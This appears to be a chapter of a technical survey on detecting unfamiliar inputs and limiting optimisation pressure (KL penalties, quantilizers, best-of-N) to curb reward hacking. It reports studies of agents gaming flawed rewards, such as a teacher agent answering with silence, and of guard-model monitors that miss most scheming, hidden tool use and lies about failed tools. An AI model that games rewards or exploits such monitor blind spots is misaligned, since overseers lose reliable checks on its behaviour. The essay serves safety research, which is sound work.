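A detector can fail because the features lack the necessary information or because it uses them badly. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of images labeled as familiar or unfamiliar. They call it an oracle because a real detector has no labeled unfamiliar images to learn from. Its accuracy on new images estimates the best any method could do with those features, although a nonlinear classifier might do somewhat better.

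Even the oracle could not fully separate ImageNet photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of similar photographs from other classes. The Mahalanobis distance did worse, largely because it also includes differences in irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions requires examples of the unfamiliar images, and the 32 best directions for one collection made others harder to detect.

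*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) also finds a gap between an oracle and detectors that never see unfamiliar examples, but it attributes some bad results to faulty tests. One benchmark's "unfamiliar" set included a class from the training data, and correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

Larger networks trained on more varied data learn more features, which improves detection, but only slowly. Li and colleagues' largest network was trained on images from across the internet, yet the oracle was still more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. At the usual threshold, detectors using this network's logits accepted 45 to 56% of those images as familiar. Some of the apparent progress also comes from an easier test, because detection improved sharply for networks that had already trained on the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes.

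Developers can instead train a network on examples of unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues trained one to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then correctly labelled bottles and cans as "anything else", but often mislabelled hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Another method trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on a broad set of outliers. This improved detection in most tests, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of known classes.

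### Uncertainty that shrinks as data grow

A single network can also estimate epistemic uncertainty. Instead of one set of weights for the last layer, developers compute a probability distribution over possible weights. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this for a reward model trained on comparisons. The distribution is approximately normal, centred on the trained weights, with covariance H⁻¹, where

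H = λI + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) uᵢuᵢᵀ

Here uᵢ is the difference in features between the two responses in comparison i, and pᵢ is the predicted probability that people prefer the first. I is the identity matrix, and λ measures how strongly developers assume beforehand that the weights are small. For two new responses whose features differ by u, the uncertainty about which is better is uᵀH⁻¹u.

Li and colleagues object that every new comparison or label narrows this distribution. With unlimited data, a classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks would have no uncertainty left about its weights, but a dog would still be an unfamiliar input. Low epistemic uncertainty therefore does not show that an input is familiar. In their experiment with a Bayesian last layer, detection got worse as the training data grew, and approached the performance of an ordinary last layer with fixed weights.

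The argument is weaker for off-manifold directions. In a simple linear model with λ = 1, the variance of the weight on a feature is 1/(1 + nv), where n is the number of examples and v is how much the feature varies in them:

| Examples | v = 1 | v = 0.0001 | v = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 1 |

If a feature never varies in the data, uncertainty about its weight never falls. If the feature varies slightly, enough data removes almost all of the uncertainty, though far more remains than for a feature that varies a lot. A detector that only ranks inputs by their uncertainty could therefore still work, but one with a fixed threshold or penalty would stop giving warnings. As the data grows, the ranking in this model approaches the Mahalanobis distance ranking, so it has the same faults.

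Epistemic uncertainty can fall as networks get larger, but this doesn't by itself show that detection has got worse. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) found that epistemic uncertainty fell as networks became wider, even on unfamiliar images. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) found that the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% in the largest networks. Detection improved with size in both studies, though only slightly in the first. These falls run against theory, since *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) explains that epistemic uncertainty should increase with the number of parameters, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways.

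### Penalising prediction error

Random network distillation trains one network to predict the outputs of a second, fixed network with random weights, using familiar inputs. If the prediction error on a new input is large, that input is probably unfamiliar. Researchers originally used this error to reward agents for exploring new situations. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) links the error to ensemble and Bayesian uncertainty in infinitely wide networks.

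Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, turn the reward into a penalty on unfamiliar responses in best-of-N, a method they call caution. They train a small network P to predict the activations T of an intermediate layer of the reward model, using a language model's own responses to the training problems of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Each new response y to a prompt x then gets the score

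r(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

where r is the reward model's score. They tested caution on GSM8K and on two harder collections that P had not trained on. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen answers:

| Selection method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone, at its best N | 79.3% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| Reward model alone, N = 512 | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
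| Reward model with penalty, N = 512 | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone, N = 512 | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty more than reversed the decline, which is the strongest recent success for this kind of warning signal. Predicting the reward model's activations also worked much better than predicting a random network's activations, which gave a final result of at most 74.9%.

The last row makes the result harder to interpret. The penalty contains no estimate of quality, and used alone, it picks the response whose activations are easiest to predict. Yet it accounts for 8.8 of the 9.6 points gained on GSM8K. On the two harder collections, adding the reward model's score made the choice worse. So the gain comes mostly from ignoring an unreliable score and choosing typical responses.

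Typical responses may be right more often partly because of their format. The prompt asked for the final answer in a fixed form. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most responses contain the correct answer, but some ignore this form and the penalty filters them out. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a wordy, wrong and badly formatted answer near the top of 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. Comparing the penalty with random choice among correctly formatted answers would show how much of the gain requires measuring unfamiliarity.

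Their theoretical result doesn't settle this either, because it assumes the common-cause view. They prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified linear model where the reward model is exactly right within a low-dimensional subspace and wrong only outside it.

### Tests on language models

Developers often use a guard model, a classifier that reads a conversation and judges whether it is unsafe. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained guard models on data that left out seven kinds of failure, then tested whether a Mahalanobis distance helped to catch them. They set the threshold so that 1% of familiar, safe conversations raised a false alarm. The table shows the share of failures caught:

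| Failure | Guard model alone | With distance |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Prompts that bypass safety training | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Lying about a missing or failed tool | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The average over these seven rises from about 31% to 38%. Feng and colleagues report higher figures, 38.8% rising to 44.8%, because their average also includes familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. For one family of models, a small guard model with the best combination of detectors did at least as well as one 20 times larger without them. But the distance still missed nearly all the insecure code and the lies about tools.

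It also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. Adding just 20 such conversations to the detector's reference data reduced this to 7.6% without lowering the average share of failures caught. However, the failures in that test were not in Swahili, and the added data would presumably make harmful Swahili conversations look more familiar to the detector too.

Averaging a signal over all the words of a long conversation can hide a lie that takes up only a few of them. Feng and colleagues found this problem with perplexity. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which monitors models that control robots, computes a Mahalanobis distance for each token and uses the largest. *AP-OOD* (2026) combines the tokens with learned weights. On a small language model, AP-OOD's average AUROC over five kinds of unfamiliar text was 0.87, compared with 0.78 for perplexity and 0.68 for a Mahalanobis distance.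 The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.35 on 4chan posts, which means it tended to rate them as more familiar than ordinary text.

*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) examined how such reversals happen. Some apparent success came only from differences in length. One distance-based score separated spam from normal messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but only 0.530 when the two groups had similar lengths. On hate speech, a classifier trained with labels reached 0.644, while a Mahalanobis distance computed from the same nine features scored 0.444.

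The average hateful message was farther from the reference data than the average normal one, but the hateful messages varied less. For example, suppose normal texts are spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and hateful ones lie very close to 0.5. About 62% of the normal texts are then farther from 0 than the hateful ones. When Saghir artificially gave both groups the same spread, the AUROC for hate speech rose to 0.545. Distance worked in other tests, including the spam test, where the same nine features gave an AUROC of 0.742 on new messages of similar length. These tests used models with at most 4 billion parameters.

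### Features that a network discards

If an unfamiliar input produces the same features as a familiar one, it also gets the same logits, confidence, energy, Mahalanobis distance and last-layer uncertainty. None of these scores can then tell the two apart, however different they look to a person.

*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) argues that ordinary training makes this likely when all the data are of one type. For example, a network that diagnoses disease from X-rays is trained only on X-rays, so the features that identify an image as an X-ray don't help it choose between diagnoses. The paper proves that a network that keeps only the information needed for its labels discards such features entirely. In practice the loss may be partial, but detectors based on networks trained on medical images still accepted 53% of handwritten digits when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images.

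Feng and colleagues saw something similar in a guard model. Its activations for familiar conversations mostly lay along a single line from safe to unsafe, and its activations for several of the unfamiliar failures lay close to that line. The researchers suggest that the network had collapsed distinctions that were irrelevant to its training.

Better scoring formulas cannot restore information that the features have lost. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that detection may be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, because any finite sample is compatible with too many possible boundaries. Detection becomes learnable if a known minimum distance separates the two groups, since a detector can then accept only inputs closer than this to a training example. But the gap has to exist in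 the space where the detector measures distance, and cats and dogs that are well separated as images may still overlap in a network's features.

Caution may partly avoid this blind spot, because its small network takes the response itself as input. If that network has not learned to ignore the same things as the reward model, it may predict the reward model's activations badly even when they are ordinary. This could help explain why more accurate predictors made worse detectors. Predictors with about half the error of the simpler ones on typical responses generally led to slightly less accurate choices at the largest N.

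For reward models, the blind spot matters most when scores are not extreme. Responses with extreme scores tend to have unusual features, which a distance measure can detect. But a legal answer that leaves out its caveats can have almost the same features as a good answer, so it gets a similar score and an ordinary distance.

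## Does keeping close to the data prevent the failures?

A detector helps only if it recognises an unfamiliar input. Developers can instead restrict the search so that it rarely or never reaches such inputs, and then they don't need to know which ones the network gets wrong.

### Penalties and restricted choices

When developers train a language model on a reward model's scores, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the language model as it was before this training. The new model π maximises

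average of r(y) − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where r(y) is the score of response y and β sets the strength of the penalty. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the known exact solution:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score. If one response scores 5 points more than another, its probability relative to the other rises 148-fold with β = 1 and about 22,000-fold with β = 0.5. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. A high enough score can make a very rare response common, though a response that the reference model cannot produce stays impossible.

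Offline reinforcement learning has its own versions of this idea. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the dataset, then picks the proposal with the highest estimated value, much like best-of-N. According to the summary in *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves all actions available but lowers the estimated values of those outside the dataset's support. CQL sets no fixed limit on how often the agent may take an action that is rare in the dataset.

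### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a rule with such a limit in a 2016 paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a q-quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top share q. The base distribution might be the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely each one is. With q = 0.01, the agent picks at random from the best 1% of what people do.

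Actions in the top share become 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest become impossible. No action's probability therefore rises by more than a factor of 1/q. Multiplying each probability by the action's cost and adding up gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected cost of the base

This holds for any measure of harm that is never negative, including harms nobody thought of. If the base causes a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 causes it at most one time in a thousand. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 0.1%.

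No other rule with this guarantee has a higher expected utility. A rule that multiplied some action's probability by more than 1/q would break the bound if that action were the only harmful one, so the best a rule can do is multiply the probabilities of the top actions by exactly 1/q.

MIRI warns that quantilizers behave poorly when making repeated decisions. If an agent makes ten decisions with q = 0.1, each decision can make its action ten times as likely, so a particular sequence of ten actions can become 10 billion times as likely. Quantilizing whole ten-step plans keeps the factor at 10, but the agent then has less freedom to choose well at each step.

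*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but its reward measured only how far it leaned forward, so a reinforcement-learning agent learned to lean over and fall. The quantilizers imitated only the human demonstrations with the highest rewards. They did better than the reinforcement-learning agent on all three tasks, but only one quantilizer, with q = 0.01 on the hopping task, clearly beat an agent that imitated all the demonstrations. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than that agent.

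The theoretical guarantee applied to only one of the tasks, a pinball game, because it requires that the reward never underrate an action by more than a known amount. To see why it needs this condition, suppose half of the base's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and half a hidden cost of 100. The base does no hidden harm on average, but a quantilizer might choose only the harmful half. The bound still holds if we count only the costs, but the base's average hidden cost is then 50 rather than zero.

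### Equal distances and unequal risks

Best-of-N has almost the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/N, since an event is at most N times as likely to occur somewhere in N draws as in one. Best-of-512 can therefore raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most about 0.05%. Its KL divergence from the reference model is at most

ln 512 − 511/512 ≈ 5.24 nats

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which researchers often treat as exact, is only an upper bound. For example, if only two responses are possible and they are equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats), however large N is. The formula is accurate when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the N draws.

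A policy limited only by a KL divergence of 5.24 nats could raise the same event's probability to about 43%. Such a policy puts a probability of 0.429 on the event and scales down everything else in proportion, which gives

0.429 · ln(429,000) + 0.571 · ln(0.571) ≈ 5.24

KL divergence is so permissive because it averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, so a 429,000-fold increase counts as only 13. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, then subtracts 1. It is at most about 255 for best-of-512. The table shows how likely a rare event can become under best-of-512 and under policies that only have to match its largest possible divergence:

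| Probability under the reference model | Best-of-512 | Any policy with chi-squared ≤ 255 | Any policy with KL ≤ 5.24 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 40% | 51% | 83% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.05% | 1.6% | 43% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.00000005% | 0.0016% | 21% |

Other measures of closeness to the reference model are worse than KL divergence. One is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. A total variation limit of 1% would let a policy take an action 1% of the time even if the reference model never takes it, which a KL limit rules out. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that under a total variation limit, only actions that maximise the flawed reward become more likely.

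The best measure also depends on the goal. Huang and Block (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N exploits the reward model when N is large. They propose a pessimistic method that aims for a high average reward, penalises chi-squared divergence, and does not get worse as N grows. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead consider the win rate, which is how often a response is better than one from the reference model. They prove that, for this goal, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, while the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse than their own. Their method limits how much of the new policy's probability exceeds M times the reference model's, and it also avoids the decline at large N.

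All the figures in the table are worst cases. The KL-penalised solution given earlier reaches 43% only if the one-in-a-million event scores about 13.5β more than everything else. Whether the loose limit matters in practice therefore depends on how large the reward model's errors can be.

### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score while its KL divergence from the reference model stays close to zero. For example, suppose that for the reference model's responses, the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion responses. A policy that produces such errors in 1% of its responses raises the average score by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that instead produces errors above 1 million once in 100,000 responses gains about the same amount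 at a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats.

True quality hardly changes in either case, because at least 99% of responses are the same as before. If the error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, its average could rise by at most 0.55 and 0.02, respectively, at these two KL divergences. For light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL penalty works as intended, with true quality rising without limit as developers relax the penalty.

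Quantilizers have a similar weakness, because they accept only actions above a threshold. When errors are heavy-tailed, the bound on harm still holds, but selecting actions this way may bring almost no benefit.

Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with extreme scores under one reward model. If a language model used the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of its responses, the KL divergence would be about 13 nats and the average score would rise by less than 0.03. That is far from the catastrophe in the theorem, although the search covered only a tiny share of possible sequences. Developers can rule out the catastrophe by limiting rewards to a fixed range, but this distorts tasks in which extremes matter. With clipped rewards, for instance, a trading agent would receive the same penalty for a huge loss as for a moderate one.

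### What an imitator cannot rule out

The reference model is a network trained to imitate people. Developers may trust the people who wrote its training data, but they penalise distance from the imitation. Cohen and colleagues argue that this difference matters most in new situations. Without data on how people act in a situation, an imitator should give some probability to many actions that people would never take, and optimisation can then select those actions.

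A policy can be close to the imitator but far from the people it imitates. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator takes it one time in 1,000. A policy identical to the imitator has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite one from the people. This can happen because training makes the imitator give a reasonable probability to everything people do, but doesn't make it rule out everything they don't do.

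Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and favours those with short programs. No past data contradict the hypothesis that people behave normally until some event that has never happened before, and then maximise the reward. If encoding this change in behaviour adds 30 bits to the program, the imitator gives the hypothesis about a billionth of the weight it gives to the normal one. A policy that follows this hypothesis incurs a KL divergence of about 21 nats only once, and can then maximise the reward indefinitely. More training data help very little, because there are always other simple events that have never happened before.

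Real networks are not ideal Bayesian imitators, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation, while unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. They capped the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

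With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the reward model scored as neutral. The first few empty lines used much of the budget, but after a series of them Mixtral predicted more, so continuing used almost none of it. With 10 nats, the agent did this only part of the time. In pairwise comparisons of the conversations, GPT-3.5 preferred unmodified Mixtral as the teacher over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

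A 10-nat budget corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so they infer that the agent moved farther from human behaviour than from Mixtral. Empty lines were no less frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a low average KL divergence per token provides little reassurance in a long conversation.

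The experiment involved only a few training runs and a mild failure. It supports the claim that optimisation finds simple behaviour that an imitator hasn't ruled out, but not the claim that the best ways to maximise a reward are usually simple.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as a remedy. It considers every hypothesis about people that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability under any of them. If three hypotheses put an action's probability at 20%, 10% and 0%, the imitator uses 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, a policy's KL divergence from this imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the people themselves, so limiting the first also limits the second. Nobody knows how to compute such an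 imitator efficiently. An ensemble might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, since it may leave out a plausible hypothesis.

### A paradox from three runs

Sahoo and colleagues report that staying closer to a reference model can make later reward hacking worse. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter language model on human preferences with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. The versions differed in the strength of the pull towards the reference model (β = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38). They then trained each version further on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models, and compared the change in this score with the change in the share of correct answers. Their measure of reward-hacking damage rose with β, from 31 to 43 to 146.

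This is weak evidence. Each strength apparently had only one run, and three unrelated numbers fall in rising order one time in six by chance, so the reported significance level of under 5% can't be right. The second-stage penalty strength also rose with β, so the comparison doesn't isolate the first stage's effect.

The damage measure is also unstable. It divides each score by its starting value and ignores periods in which the reward model's score grew less than accuracy did. In the run with the lowest β, the difference in growth fell as low as minus 3 million, perhaps because a starting value was close to zero.

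Sahoo and colleagues suggest that conservative training narrows the range of responses and pushes them into regions where the reward models have little data. Their measurements don't support this. The three versions had almost the same entropy before the second stage, and the most conservative one wrote responses that were closer to the reward models' training data. The reward models did disagree more about those responses, but unfamiliarity is a hard way to explain that. The study gives a reason to test whether conservative training helps, but it doesn't establish that the training does harm.

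### Harm in familiar behaviour

Even a perfect limit on distance allows the harm already in the base. Ordinary text includes fraud, insults and bad advice, and a language model close to that text can produce all of them. The quantilizer bound then gives little protection. If the base causes serious harm one time in 100, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 could cause it every time.

One reply is that developers can choose the base. Cohen and colleagues point out that people whose behaviour serves as the base need not be trustworthy in every way, as long as they avoid the outcomes developers want to prevent. Someone who is sometimes rude but would never disable a safety system is a good enough base for preventing an AI from disabling one. Developers make a similar choice with activation capping, described earlier, which keeps activations in a desirable part of their natural range.

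*when to use quantilization* offers another reply. It suggests that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but should not leave out mistakes that they often make themselves. The reward then penalises common harms, which developers know about, and staying close to the base limits rare ones that they overlooked. The essay argues that nothing can guarantee good performance without the assumption that teachers mention their own common mistakes.

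The assumption is reasonable for insults and fraud, which developers can recognise and penalise. It is doubtful for flattery, because flattery is common in the data and human judges often reward it. Neither the reward nor the limit then removes the flattery.

A rare disaster can also result from steps that are each common. People often write short programs, copy files and send emails, but they hardly ever combine these steps in a way that would cause harm. A limit on each step would allow the harmful combination, so the limit has to apply to the whole plan. The base must also give realistic probabilities to whole plans, and these are harder to learn than the probability of the next step.

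### The cost of conservatism

New good ideas are also rare in the data, and the quantilizer bound applies to them as much as to disasters. Suppose an excellent solution has a probability of one in a billion under the base distribution. With q = 0.001, the agent finds it at most one time in a million. A 50% chance of finding it would require a q of at most two in a billion, and under that bound a disaster with a base probability of one in a million could happen every time. Because the limit depends only on how rare an action is, no choice of q can allow breakthroughs while ruling out equally rare disasters. Only the utility function distinguishes the two, and the limit is there because that function has errors.

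MIRI accepts that quantilizers are less likely to find extraordinary strategies, which reduces both the benefits and the risks of very capable systems. Cohen and colleagues likewise expect their method to allow decent superhuman performance without catastrophe, but not the best possible performance.

The lost performance may be acceptable when ordinary good work is enough. If quality is normally distributed and the agent can rank actions correctly, a random pick from the top 0.1% is on average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. An agent limited to q = 0.001 can therefore still do much better than typical behaviour. The loss matters most in research and design, where people want something that hardly anyone would have produced.

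Developers can also apply the limit more selectively. Yu and colleagues argue that a limit on the whole distribution is too conservative because it treats all unfamiliar responses alike, even those the reward model probably scores correctly. Their caution penalty, described earlier, applies to each response separately, so a slightly unfamiliar response can still be chosen if its score is high enough. But this method again needs a detector, and it lacks the quantilizer's guarantee against harms that nobody anticipated.

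A third option is for developers to test unusual plans in a simulator or on a small scale, add the results to the data and then relax the limit around the plans that turn out well. This works only for plans that people can test safely and whose results they can judge. Retraining reward models on optimised responses is similar, and it reduced overoptimisation in the experiments described earlier. If developers also make each newly trained model the next reference model, the limits multiply, so three rounds that each allow a thousandfold increase together allow a billionfold one. Developers then need to measure the total distance from a model they trust, as well as the distance covered in the latest round.
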